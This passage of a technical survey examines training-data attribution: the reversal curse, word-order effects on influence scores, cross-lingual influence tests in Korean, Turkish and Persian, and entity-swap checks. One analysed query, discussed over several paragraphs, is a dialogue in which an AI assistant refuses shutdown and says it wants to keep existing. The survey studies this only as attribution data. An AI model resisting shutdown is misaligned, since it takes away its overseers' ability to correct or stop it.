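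*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, another 2026 paper, proves a similar result for a simplified model. Under its assumptions, training only on forward facts fills in the block of a weight matrix that stores those facts but leaves the block needed for the reversed facts at zero. The correct answer to a reversed question then scores the same as every wrong answer. The comparison with random names suggests the same for real models.

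The two experiments partly make up for each other's limitations. Berglund and colleagues used fine-tuning, which measures what a model actually learns, but they used synthetic facts and did no pretraining. Grosse and colleagues studied pretrained models but relied on approximate influence scores. Neither compared fine-tuning results with influence scores on the same model and sentences. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) fine-tunes a model on one example and records how its other outputs change. Applying this method to the six groups of Astrobia sequences would show whether the actual changes follow the scores.

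### Training that makes reversal possible

Models can know real facts in both directions because their training data often contains both orders. Berglund and colleagues give the example of a text that introduces Valentina Tereshkova as the first woman to travel to space, then puts the description before the name: "As the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova later became...". *RECALL* (2025) studies how patterns that occur naturally in pretraining data reduce the reversal curse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the failure persists even after training on trillions of tokens because rare facts have fewer chances to appear in both orders. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and performance on reversal tasks improved greatly.

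Changing the training objective can also help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks, reached about 80% accuracy on one reversal task, compared with 0% for Llama.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that reversal accuracy depends on the training objective. They compared ordinary next-token prediction with two objectives that hide some of the words. The first trains BERT-Large to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. The second gives Gemma-3 4B a sentence with words hidden and trains it to produce the complete sentence. On Berglund and colleagues' fictitious celebrities, reversal accuracy was 86.4% for the first objective, 45.0% for the second, and near zero for next-token prediction. The first two figures come from different models, so they don't show which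 of the two objectives is better.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then repeated the training without hiding the entity that the reversed question asks for. Accuracy fell to 0% for both methods. A sentence seems to support an answer only if training on it makes the model predict that answer from the rest of the fact. Ordinary training makes the model predict whatever comes last, while training with hidden words can make it predict either end.

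Coda-Forno and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that even a model that succeeds at reversal stores a fact and its reverse as two separate entries. Across 20 facts, the model's internal states for a statement and its reverse stayed far apart. A linear classifier also had trouble distinguishing the shift between a fact and its reverse from the shift between two different facts. For Gemma this happened even when the two facts were unrelated, and for BERT mainly when they were about the same entity. The tests covered only linear structure, so a more complicated link could exist.

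Attribution methods could be checked on models that learn by filling in hidden words. In such a model, a document in the reversed order should support the query, provided the influence score also uses that training objective for the document. If the score still fell to the level of the name alone, the attribution method would be at fault. For models that learn by next-token prediction, the fine-tuning results suggest the fall is mostly correct.

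### Paraphrases that keep the order

Grosse and colleagues' experiment therefore supports a limited kind of paraphrase invariance. A document can express a relation in different words and keep its influence, as long as the names stay the same and the relation comes before the answer. Putting the answer first breaks this invariance, even if every word is the same.

Word order can reverse a ranking. For the George Washington query, word matching ranks "George Washington was the first President of the United States" above "No one held the highest American office before George Washington". An influence method may well rank the second sentence higher, because the first puts the name before the office, which is the wrong order for this query. A fact-checker would accept either sentence as a source. This mismatch between factual support and influence may be one reason why, in Chang and colleagues'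 comparison, sentences known to state a fact raised the answer's probability less than sentences chosen by a gradient method.

Attribution tests that paraphrase documents should separate rewording from reordering. A language model asked to reword "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" may easily reorder it as "*Abyssal Melodies* is the work of Uriah Hawthorne". If a test averages over both orders, a drop in retention caused by the position of the answer could be mistaken for dependence on particular words. The test should also reverse the query, with "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of" as the prompt and "the Republic of Astrobia" as the completion. The sentence that lost its influence on the original query should then score highly, and the sentence that kept its influence should lose most of it.

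## Translated queries and cross-lingual influence in large models

Translating a query's prompt and completion into a language such as Korean removes almost every word they share with an English document. If the document still raises the probability of the Korean completion, shared words can explain very little of its influence.

### What survives translation

Some tokens survive translation. Names usually keep their spelling between languages that use the Latin alphabet, and numerals, chemical formulas and computer code look the same almost everywhere. Loanwords can match in part, as a tokenizer may split the Turkish "hidrojen" and "oksijen" into some of the same pieces as "hydrogen" and "oxygen". The Korean words, "suso" and "sanso" in Latin letters, have no such overlap with the English. Formatting also carries over, including numbered lists and speaker labels in dialogue. A lexical baseline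 for this test should therefore count the model's own tokens, because BM25 on whole words would treat "hidrojen" and "hydrogen" as unrelated.

Bilingual documents are a bigger problem. A page that gives each sentence in English and then in Korean shares words with both versions of the query, so it could rank highly for both through word matching alone. A researcher can remove such pages before ranking, but the model may have learned from them to process the two languages in similar ways. Without that similarity, English text could hardly influence Korean text. An influence score describes small changes around the finished model, so it measures the English document's influence but not where the link between the languages came from.

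Training experiments suggest that bilingual documents are only part of that link. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares models trained with and without them. On XQuAD, a cross-lingual question-answering benchmark, the models without bilingual documents did worse throughout training, but on MLQA, a similar benchmark, the training curves overlapped. The study also paired the same English data with three different second languages, and scores on an English sentence-completion benchmark varied with the second language. Text in one language can evidently affect what a model does in another, although benchmark scores don't show which documents are responsible.

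Translation also changes word order, and influence depends on the relation coming before the answer. Korean and Turkish normally put the verb last. A natural translation of "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen" therefore names the two elements before the verb that means "is composed of", so the model has to predict "hydrogen" from little more than the word for water. An English document could lose influence for this reason even if the model handled the two vocabularies equally well.

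### The Korean and Turkish experiment

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues tried translation on two of their queries, the factual query about the composition of water and the dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For each query, they scanned at least ten million sequences and took the ten most influential English ones in each of the four models, which range from 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They then translated both queries by hand into Korean and Turkish and measured the same English sequences' influence on the translated queries, which gave 160 scores in total.

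In the smallest model, the English sequences had almost no influence on either query in either language, but their influence increased gradually with model size. Anthropic's summary of the research describes the cross-lingual influence on the shutdown query as "considerably stronger with model size". The results appear as rows of shaded cells, one cell per sequence, with no numbers, so nobody can calculate retention from them.

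The Korean results are the most informative, since Korean has a different alphabet from English and shares little vocabulary with it. The largest model's top documents for the shutdown query seemed to match its theme more than its words, but they still shared some words with it. Translating the query into Korean removes nearly all of this overlap, and some influence remains.

None of the four models wrote these texts. The English reply came from an assistant built on a larger model, and human translators wrote the Korean and Turkish versions. An influence score is still well defined for text a model didn't write, even if the model would never have produced it.

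### What could produce the rise with size

Each model had its own ten sequences, so both the documents and the model's response to them changed with model size. The smallest model's top documents for the shutdown query, such as the passage about Anglican bishops, are irrelevant to a Korean sentence about an AI system, so they should have little influence on it however well the model connects the two languages. The largest model's top documents were about survival, which is more relevant to the translated query. The choice of documents could therefore explain part of the rise for the shutdown query. It is a weaker explanation for the water query, because the top documents for simple facts often contain the answer at every model size. Scoring one fixed set of documents in all four models would separate the two changes.

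Alternatively, the smallest model may have known very little Korean or Turkish. To predict a Korean sentence better, a model that has mostly learned which characters tend to follow one another needs to learn Korean spelling and grammar, which an English document about survival can't teach. Cross-lingual influence would then rise with model size because larger models are better at Korean. This would be a real property of the models and not an attribution error, but less interesting than a growing ability to represent ideas independently of language. Repeating the test in a language that the smallest model already handles well would help distinguish the two explanations.

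The shading could also exaggerate the trend, depending on its scale. Grosse and colleagues print scores for highly ranked documents in both the smallest and the largest model for seven English queries. In all seven, the score is lower in the largest model, by a factor of 2 to 27. If the shading uses one scale for all four models, the translated scores rose while the English scores probably fell, which makes the result stronger than it looks. If each model's shading is relative to its own English scores, a constant influence on the translations would look like a rise. For example, the top English score for the query about trading harmlessness for helpfulness falls from 0.681 to 0.126, so a translated score that stayed at 0.01 would go from 1.5% to 7.9% of the English score. The text describes the influence itself as increasing, which favors the first reading, but confirming that would require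 the scores behind the shading.

In the translated shutdown query, the speaker labels "Human:" and "Assistant:" are still in English, and as part of the prompt they affect the model's activations. A larger model may have learned that "Assistant:" introduces a reply from an AI system. This could connect the Korean reply to English stories about AI even if the model understood the Korean poorly, so the labels could contribute to the rise. They can't explain the rise for the water query, whose English version has no labels.

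The experiment as reported also lacks an unrelated query. Without one, it is unclear whether the English documents support this particular Korean reply or almost any Korean text. Generic documents could produce the trend if their effect on foreign-language text grew with model size. The experiment already contains the material for a simple control, which is to swap the two sets of documents. Let $D_s$ and $D_w$ be the English sequences for the shutdown and water queries, let $s'$ and $w'$ be the Korean translations of those queries, and let $\bar{\mathcal{I}}_q(D)$ be the average influence of a set $D$ on a query $q$. Then

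$$\Delta = \left[\bar{\mathcal{I}}_{s'}(D_s) + \bar{\mathcal{I}}_{w'}(D_w)\right] - \left[\bar{\mathcal{I}}_{s'}(D_w) + \bar{\mathcal{I}}_{w'}(D_s)\right]$$

compares the matching pairs with the swapped ones. If a set of documents raises the probability of both Korean completions by the same amount, its effect cancels. So does anything that makes one query equally easy for both sets to influence. A $\Delta$ that grows with model size would show that the documents' content matters. It would not rule out a match between dialogue in the documents and dialogue in the shutdown query, since the water query isn't a dialogue. A Korean conversation with the same speaker labels but another subject would be a better control for that.

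The translations have small faults. Near the end of the Turkish reply, the assistant says twice, in almost the same words, that it enjoys living and learning and wants to go on as long as possible. The English reply says this only once. A document that supports this sentiment might therefore get credit for it twice in Turkish. However, a model can largely copy the second sentence from the first, and larger models are probably better at copying, so the repetition should contribute less as models grow. It also can't explain the rise in Korean. The Korean reply changes the meaning slightly by having the assistant say that it wants to keep doing what it is doing now. That may lower the influence of documents about survival, but it doesn't obviously favor larger models.

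Choosing documents by their English scores also lowers their expected scores on any second query, because of the selection bias described earlier. This would create a rise with model size only if the smaller models' scores contained more noise. Correcting for the information in each completion would probably make the rise steeper, because larger models should find the same Korean sentence less surprising. Grosse and colleagues split each layer's curvature matrices into two blocks to save memory, but they did this only for the 52-billion-parameter model, so it can't explain a gradual increase that begins in the smaller models.

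The order of the four models is unlikely to be due to chance. If size made no difference, the chance of them falling in order of size would be 1 in 24 for one query and 1 in 576 for two independent queries. But two queries are weak evidence of how common the pattern is, and neither involves mathematics, code or a less familiar fact. With only ten documents per query and heavy-tailed scores, one or two documents could account for most of the influence.

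Grosse and colleagues did not rank the pool again for the translated queries. This omission can't explain the rise, but the English documents could have kept some influence and still ranked far below Korean documents about survival. Adding the translated queries to the original scan would have shown whether they ranked that low.

The rise in cross-lingual influence with model size is probably real. The water query shows the same pattern, and it avoids the problems with speaker labels and mostly avoids those with changing documents. It is still unclear how much of the rise reflects better knowledge of Korean and Turkish, and how specific the influence is to the content of the queries.

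### Foreign documents behind English answers

Ruis and colleagues found cross-lingual influence in the other direction, from foreign-language documents to English answers. They ranked five million pretraining documents by influence for 40 factual questions in each of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Some of the highly ranked documents that contained answers were in Spanish, Portuguese or French. This experiment ranked the whole pool, unlike the Korean and Turkish one, so these documents had more influence than almost all the others, including most of the English ones.

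For a question about the world's tallest mountain and its height, the influential documents included a Portuguese news report about Samantha Larson, a 19-year-old American who had climbed "Monte Everest". The report describes the mountain as the highest in the world, at 8,848 meters, and places it on the border between Nepal and Tibet. For the question about the capital of Belgium, the answer appeared in French and Spanish documents. The French document, about tensions between Flemish and Walloon politicians, mentions "la capitale bilingue, Bruxelles" in passing.

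The Everest report and the model's English answer both name Everest, Nepal and Tibet and give a height of 8,849 meters. The report names Everest before calling it the highest mountain, so it probably does little to help the model predict "Everest" from the question. But it gives the height and the two border regions after the name, as the English answer does, so much of its influence may come from those details. Most of that influence might come from the names Nepal and Tibet alone.

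The French report is a somewhat better example. It makes clear from the start that the subject is Belgium, and it puts the word for "capital" before the answer. The tokenizer may also split "Bruxelles" and "Brussels" differently.

A test like the one with the Astrobia sentences could measure how much the names contribute. It would compare the influence scores of the full Portuguese report, a version with only "Everest", "Nepal" and "Tibet", and a version that keeps those names but replaces the rest with Portuguese text that means something else. If the bare names had nearly as much influence as the full report, the example would mainly show the effect of shared tokens in a foreign-language document.

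Ruis and colleagues' search method favored cases with shared tokens. They did not translate all the documents, and they noticed a foreign-language answer only when it contained one of their keywords. They could easily have missed a Korean or Arabic report that spelled Everest in its own script. They found 8 such cases for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4 for the 35-billion-parameter model, and they say they probably missed most of the others.

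These counts are too incomplete to contradict the rise with model size, and Ruis and colleagues attach no meaning to the difference. Also, only 16 of the 40 questions were the same for both models. The larger model's questions were more obscure, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened, and fewer foreign-language documents are likely to contain the answers. In total, Ruis and colleagues found an answer 30 times in the top 500 documents for the smaller model and 15 times for the larger one. If those totals include the foreign-language cases, these make up about 27% of the total for each model.

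### Other languages and open models

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no replication of the Korean and Turkish experiment on an open model, so the evidence that cross-lingual influence grows with model size comes only from the 2023 results. In earlier work on fine-tuning, *How do languages influence each other?* (Choenni, Garrette and Shutova, 2023) used TracIn to find the examples that most influenced a multilingual model's predictions in a given language. The models relied on examples in several languages, and did so more as fine-tuning progressed.

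A replication is difficult partly because it needs both a multilingual model and its pretraining data. *Semantic Pivots Enable Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that few multilingual models come with public checkpoints and training data. Its experiments use the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo, whose developers published the data for each training step. The researchers extracted French, Chinese and Japanese documents from that data, so a translation test in those languages looks feasible. But the model is only slightly larger than the one in which Grosse and colleagues found almost no cross-lingual influence. A negative result would therefore agree with the earlier experiment without testing whether cross-lingual influence rises with model size. That test requires several models of different sizes trained on the same data.

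*Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) divides a multilingual model's pretraining data into nine languages and estimates how much each language's data contributes to the model's predictions over the course of training. These estimates could show whether English data contributes more to Korean predictions as a model improves. They would not identify the documents responsible, and a language's large total could come from many small, generic contributions.

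*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) tests whether attribution can identify a particular text across languages, a question the Korean and Turkish experiment leaves open. Each English example has four translations, and the candidate pool contains the translations of every example from the same domain. An attribution method ranks the pool for one English example, and its accuracy is the share of the top four candidates that are translations of that example. Random guessing would average $1/n$ for a domain with $n$ English examples. A method can't score well by ranking the same generic documents highly for every example, because each candidate is a translation of only one example.

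The examples come from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The word problems are a weaker test because translation leaves their numbers unchanged. For example, the "48" in the problem about Natalia's clips would probably appear in all four translations, so a method that matched only digits might find many of the right candidates. Running BM25 on the numbers alone would show how much of a method's accuracy matching numbers could explain. Even accuracy well above that baseline would show only that the method recognizes translations, since the test doesn't measure whether training on a translation makes the English answer more likely.

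## Checking cross-lingual influence with parallel data and removed facts

If a training example helps a model because of its content, a translation of that example should help too. Some fine-tuning datasets contain the same examples in several languages, so a researcher can check whether an attribution method gives translations of the same example similar ranks. In a stricter test, the researcher removes a fact from one language's training data and then asks the model for it in that language.

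### Counting translations among the top examples

Choenni and colleagues (2023) used parallel data to study XLM-R, a pretrained multilingual model, on two classification tasks. In XNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In PAWS-X, it judges whether two sentences built from nearly the same words mean the same thing. For each task, they fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples in each of five languages, 10,000 in total. The languages were English, French, German, Spanish, and either Russian (for XNLI) or Korean (for PAWS-X).

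They took 25 test items per language that the model had classified correctly and used TracIn to score all 10,000 training examples for each item. They replaced TracIn's dot products with cosine similarity to keep examples with unusually large gradients from dominating the rankings. To check the scores, they removed between 50 and 250 of the top examples and retrained the model. Its confidence in the right answer fell, but removing more than about 100 examples made little further difference, so they analysed the top 100.

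Each language relied on its own examples more than on those of any other language, but many of the top examples came from elsewhere. Even with twice as much PAWS-X data in one language, more than half of that language's top examples still came from the others, except for Korean. Korean examples made up about 13% of the top PAWS-X examples on average, compared with the 20% expected if language made no difference. Shared tokens may explain part of that 13%, since only about 11% of these Korean examples were entirely in the Korean alphabet. The rest contained other text, such as names in Latin letters.

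Choenni and colleagues counted how many of the top examples from other languages were translations of top examples from the test item's own language. They could not count translations of the test items themselves because the training data did not contain those items. The share was 58% to 62% for XNLI and 31% to 46% for PAWS-X, depending on the test language. Chance would give at most 5%, because 100 top examples cover at most 100 of the 2,000 different contents. Scores in this model evidently depend on content that translations share.

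Translations may rank highly for reasons unrelated to the specific content of the test item. A generic example would rank highly in every language it was translated into. Both tasks have only two possible answers, so unrelated examples can push the model towards the same one. On XNLI, the average influence of all German training examples on English test items was 0.633, nearly as high as the 0.657 for English examples. Comparing the top-ranked translations for two unrelated test items would show how many are generic.

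Some matches share a pattern more than a subject. One Spanish test item lists the professional societies of a man named Winarsky, then repeats the list in another order. Its top three examples are a German pair about the languages a woman speaks, and the English and French versions of a pair about a festival's sponsors. All three also reorder a list without changing its meaning, which is useful for recognizing paraphrases but unrelated to Winarsky.

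Choenni and colleagues also fine-tuned a model for PAWS-X without any Korean data. Translations of the influential Korean examples made up only 5% of the new top examples. For a model trained without Spanish, the figure was 14%. However, only 4% of the influential examples in other languages reached the top 100 again in the model without Korean, although they were still in its training data. A random choice of 100 from the remaining 8,000 examples would include 1.25% of them on average. Retraining may therefore change the rankings a lot whatever data is missing, and a second run on the full dataset would show how much they change when none is missing.

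The whole analysis covers 125 test items per task. *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks* (2023) used 500 test items per language, with a pool of the same size, to compare a full model with parts of it specialised for each language.

*The Echoes of Multilinguality* (2024) comes closer to testing whether attribution survives translation of the query, because it keeps the fine-tuning language fixed and varies the test language. It looks for the training examples that changed the cultural values a model expresses. On one of its two corpora, up to 20% of the top 100 examples stayed influential across test languages after fine-tuning in Farsi or Hindi, 49% after Korean and 62% after Russian. These differences make it risky to generalize from one training language.

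All of these results concern fine-tuning. XLM-R had already learned to process several languages during pretraining, and fine-tuning mostly taught it to use that knowledge for a task. Learning to recognize paraphrases from German examples is different from learning a fact in German, such as where someone died, and stating it in Spanish.

### Removing a fact from the Persian data

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested whether facts transfer from English to Persian. They started with a 572-million-parameter model trained only on English text and code, then continued pretraining it on up to 60.5 billion tokens of Persian. They mixed in some of the earlier English data to preserve what the model had already learned.

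Such a model could give the right answer in Persian for three reasons:

- It learned the fact in English and can use it in Persian.
- It learned the fact from the Persian text.
- It guessed from a cue, for example by linking a Persian-sounding name with an Iranian city.

A correct answer in Persian shows cross-lingual transfer only if the model didn't learn the fact from Persian text or guess it from a cue. Deleting sentences from the Persian corpus blocks learning from Persian text. To make guessing harder, Oji and colleagues used wrong answers that the same cue would also suggest, such as other large Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace.

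The test covers 500 facts of 20 types, such as Albert Einstein's place of death (Princeton). A native speaker wrote five Persian sentences for each type of fact. The researchers completed each sentence with the right answer and with each of four wrong ones, and the answer with the highest average log-probability counted as the model's choice. Random guessing would score 20%. The English-only model scored 26.0% on the hard alternatives without any training on Persian, so the researchers treated that as the floor.

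| Persian training data | Accuracy with hard alternatives | Accuracy with random alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Full corpus | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Sentences naming the subject replaced with neutral ones | 28.0% | 35.2% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 61.4% |

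Removing sentences that name both Einstein and Princeton leaves other sentences in the same document that may connect them. After this removal, the model still correctly answered 30.1% of the Persian questions about facts that it got wrong in English, and those answers are unlikely to come from English. Removing every sentence that names the subject lowered the figure to 24.4%, about the same as for the English-only model. Retraining experiments that delete only sentences with both entities may likewise leave the fact learnable from the rest of the corpus.

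Removing every mention of the subjects took out 8.5% of the Persian tokens, and accuracy dropped. The loss of text itself does not explain the drop, because removing 7.8% of the tokens from sentences that mention none of the subjects or answers had almost no effect.

With the subjects removed and hard alternatives used, accuracy was 6.4 percentage points above the floor, or about 32 of the 500 facts. With the full corpus, it was 20.6 points above the floor. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the 6.4-point difference would be about 3 points, so that difference alone is modest evidence of transfer.

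Better evidence comes from separating the facts by whether the model knew them in English. After subject removal, the model answered 39.9% of the known facts correctly in Persian and 24.4% of the others, a gap of 15.5 points. The English-only model had a gap of only 3.4 points, so the larger gap is unlikely to arise just because some facts are easier to guess, and some transfer seems real. But 39.9% is not the rate of transfer, even though Oji and colleagues call this measure "Transfer", because a model trained only on the full Persian corpus scored 39.0% with no English knowledge to transfer.

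Facts transferred from English to Persian more often when English text mentioned their subjects more often. Among facts the model knew in English, Persian accuracy was near the floor for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions and 46% to 51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million. Persian historical figures and other subjects tied to the Persian-speaking world had a median of only 284 English mentions, compared with 196,000 for the rest. The model correctly answered only 21.1% of the English questions about these Persian subjects, so it knew few facts that could transfer.

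For subjects with 100,000 to one million Persian mentions in the original corpus, the same measure was 73% with the full corpus and 49% after subject removal. Oji and colleagues conclude that transfer accounts for most of the performance on these facts. That seems too generous, because the English-only model scored 27.5% on this measure across all facts. Subtracting that score from both figures leaves 45.5 points with the full corpus and 21.5 points after removal, which is slightly less than half.

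Subject removal may also understate transfer. It deletes the Persian spelling of "Einstein" along with the facts about him, so the model has to connect a name it has never seen in Persian with the English one. To address this, Oji and colleagues put the names back in neutral sentences, but accuracy fell to 28.0%. When they tested with questions instead of statements, however, the model trained with neutral sentences scored 2.9 points higher on hard alternatives than the one trained without the names. The neutral sentences came from a pool of only 100 for each kind of subject, and the repetition may itself have lowered accuracy. It remains unclear how many facts fail to transfer because the model can't match the names.

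### Fact frequency during pretraining

One can look for cross-lingual influence without deleting any data by finding facts that a model recalls in a language even though they rarely appear in that language in its training data. Liu, Wang and colleagues did this in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) with OLMo-7B, a mostly English model with public training data and checkpoints. They tested its recall of 1,197 facts in 12 languages at many points in pretraining, and counted the documents that contained both the subject and the answer in each language.

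The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was 0.93 at the last checkpoint studied, after about 1.7 trillion tokens. The correlation was weak after 10,000 training steps but strong after 30,000. English accuracy reached about 80% by step 50,000 and hardly improved after that.

Predicting whether the model would get an individual fact right was harder. For each language, Liu and colleagues chose the frequency threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. This rule was correct for 60% to 84% of facts. Its mistakes included many facts that fell below the threshold but that the model got right, including 238 in Korean and 248 in Ukrainian. The researchers attribute most of these to transfer from English.

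However, the threshold was 402 documents for Korean and 3,485 for Arabic, so the model may have been trained on some of these "low-frequency" facts hundreds or thousands of times in the language of the question. The counts miss documents that use a different form of a name. Many of the surprising successes also involve relations with few possible answers, such as a country's continent or a person's religion, which are easier to guess.

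Liu and colleagues also compared the model's internal states for each question with those for its English version. The states were more similar for the surprising successes than for rare facts that the model got wrong, which is consistent with transfer. But a clear and lasting difference in similarity appeared only after about 50,000 training steps, and the model could recall more than 60% of these facts in Arabic, Greek and Korean within the first 20,000. The later difference therefore can't explain how the model first became able to answer correctly.

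The study therefore identifies likely cases of transfer but does not establish how many there are. Oji and colleagues' experiment is better suited to that question because it controls the model's Persian training data, although it uses a much smaller model.

### How many foreign examples replace one native example

Invented facts allow even tighter control. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, added 2,048 of them to the pretraining data of bilingual models. One states that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in different wordings. They then fitted the accuracy on fact $f$ in language $A$ as

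$$\text{acc}_A(f) = \alpha + \beta_A N_A(f) + \beta_B N_B(f) + \varepsilon$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of exposures in the two languages. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ gives the value of reading the fact once in language $B$ compared with reading it once in language $A$.

Averaged over both directions, the ratio was 0.9% for an English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters, 1.9% for English–Russian, and 5.9% for a model with 7 billion parameters. Taken literally, 0.9% means that about 111 exposures in the other language have the same effect as one in the language of the question, and 5.9% means about 17. The conversion is rough because accuracy doesn't rise in a straight line with exposure.

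To find out why the ratio is so low, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that differed only in their token IDs. The copies had the same grammar, word order and content, but no tokens in common. The ratio was −2.6% for the small model and −1.5% for the large one, which amounts to no transfer. When each token shared half of its vector with its counterpart in the other copy, the ratio rose to 82.7%.

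This may explain why cross-lingual influence is hard to separate from the effect of shared tokens. Names and numbers that look the same in both languages could match directly and may also help the model learn that the surrounding words correspond. The two copies of English are an extreme case, though, since natural languages usually share some tokens and appear together in some documents.

Models trained on both languages still predicted text slightly better than models trained on only one language's half of the data. Data in one language evidently helped the models predict text in the other, even though almost no facts transferred between the two.

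### Influence scores and correct answers

At first sight, these results conflict with the 2023 experiment in which English documents gained influence on Korean and Turkish text as models grew. But a document can make an answer likelier without making it the model's choice. For a right answer $y$ and its strongest rival $y'$, the model chooses correctly only if the margin

$$m = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y' \mid x)$$

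is positive. A document changes this margin by its influence on $y$ minus its influence on $y'$.

Suppose a model gives the right city a probability of 1% and a wrong one 5%, so that $m = -1.61$. English documents that together add 0.5 to the log-probability of the right city would raise its probability to about 1.65%. This is a clear positive influence, but the wrong city would still be more likely. If the documents also added 0.4 to the wrong city's log-probability, because the model learned from them that the person lived in America, the margin would improve by only 0.1. Hard alternatives reveal this problem because the same general knowledge often supports all of them.

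Sampling a single answer can also hide knowledge that a model has. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* that models often fail in another language because their answers there vary more. Combining several responses raised the models' transfer scores by up to 12 points. Variation between answers is less likely to explain the Persian result, since Oji and colleagues compared average log-probabilities over five sentences instead of sampling a single answer.

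The tasks also differ. The influence experiment used a long reply about being shut down and a very common fact about water. An English story about survival can help a model predict many words of a long reply without supplying any particular fact. Evidence on bilingual documents supports treating such tasks separately. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, removing bilingual documents, about 2% of the corpus, lowered a standard translation score from 22.3 to 9.8. Performance on cross-lingual question answering, where the prompt includes a passage containing the answer, fell by only about 10% on average.

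In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast between reading a fact and recalling it. They asked about topics with a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 34.5% of the questions correctly in both the article's language and the test language. When the prompt included the relevant passage in its original language, the figure was 94.3%. The model could use a passage in one language to answer questions in another, but it often failed to recall the same facts from training, much as models can reverse a statement in the prompt but not one they learned in training.

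Differences in model size probably matter more. Oji and colleagues' model is smaller than the 810-million-parameter model in which English documents had almost no influence on Korean or Turkish, so the two results agree. Gaber and colleagues' increase from 0.9% to 5.9% is also in the same direction as the 2023 trend, although two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Larger models do not transfer facts reliably either. Goldman and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 billion to more than 70 billion parameters and measured how often a fact known in its original language was also available in another. The rate rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but by only about 7 points beyond that. This may understate the improvement, because larger models know more facts in the original language, and the extra facts are probably rarer and harder to transfer. Following the same facts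 across model sizes would avoid this problem. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may not show the same slowdown.

The choice of languages is less likely to explain the conflict. Goldman and colleagues found that facts transferred more easily between languages with the same script, which puts Persian at a disadvantage. But Korean also has its own script, and the rise in influence appeared in Korean too.

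Cross-lingual influence can correlate with recall when it is measured relative to influence within one language. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained tiny models of about 2 million parameters on facts in two artificial languages. They measured gradient similarity between versions of the same fact in different languages and divided it by the similarity within one language. Across models, this ratio correlated at 0.94 with accuracy on facts learned in the other language. The correlation doesn't prove that one caused the other, because the amount of parallel data affected both and names kept the same tokens in both languages. But it is a reason to compare an English document's influence on a Korean answer with that of its Korean translation, instead of looking at the English score alone. If both scores rise by the same factor as models get larger, the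 model has become easier to influence in Korean without sharing more between languages.

Researchers could test the connection more directly with Oji and colleagues' Persian models. They could score the influence of English documents about the removed subjects on the right Persian answer and on each hard alternative, then subtract the second score from the first. The difference should be larger for facts that the model gets right in Persian than for those it knows only in English. If it were the same for both groups, the influence scores would be measuring some kind of help other than factual transfer.

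## Swapping entities, numbers and variable names

Entity substitution replaces the names, numbers or variable names in a query and keeps the rest. Unlike paraphrase or translation, it may turn the query into a different question. Whether the attribution should change too depends on what the replaced item contributed.

### Incidental and fact-bearing entities

The procedure for finding the slope of the line through (94, 62) and (95, 19) is the same for any other two points, so a document that teaches it should keep its influence when the numbers change. But the answer to a question about a country's capital depends on the country. If Norway replaces Belgium in the question, a document that taught the model about Brussels should have little influence, and other documents should become influential instead.

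A single query often allows both kinds of swap.

| Query | Swap that should keep the support | Swap that should move it |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher in Leeds asks for the capital of Belgium | Leeds becomes York | Belgium becomes Norway |
| Find the slope of the line through two points | New points | "Slope" becomes "midpoint" |
| Explain a function that performs a binary search | New variable names | A function that checks the items one by one |

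A poor attribution method can pass either half of this test. If it ranks the same generic documents first for every query, its list survives the change from Leeds to York, but also the change from Belgium to Norway. If its rankings are random noise, the Brussels documents drop out when the country changes, but they also drop out when only the teacher's town does. Let $R_{\text{inc}}$ be the retention after an incidental swap and $R_{\text{fact}}$ the retention after a fact-bearing one. The difference

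$$\Delta R = R_{\text{inc}} - R_{\text{fact}}$$

is about $1-1=0$ for the generic method and about $0-0=0$ for the noisy one. A good method should score well above zero. It need not reach 1, because a page that lists European capitals really does support both "Brussels" and "Oslo".

Swaps that change the fact usually change the completion too, so word matching detects them easily. BM25 will drop the Brussels documents when the answer becomes "Oslo". A swap that keeps the answer, as in the Constitutional Convention control, is harder to detect this way. For example, replacing Brazil with Angola in a question about official languages leaves the answer as Portuguese.

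### The same procedure with other numbers

In 2024, Ruis and colleagues tested the role of incidental numbers in attribution to pretraining data. They used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. For each answer, they scored five million 512-token pretraining documents. They drew six documents from each training batch so that the sample would resemble the whole corpus.

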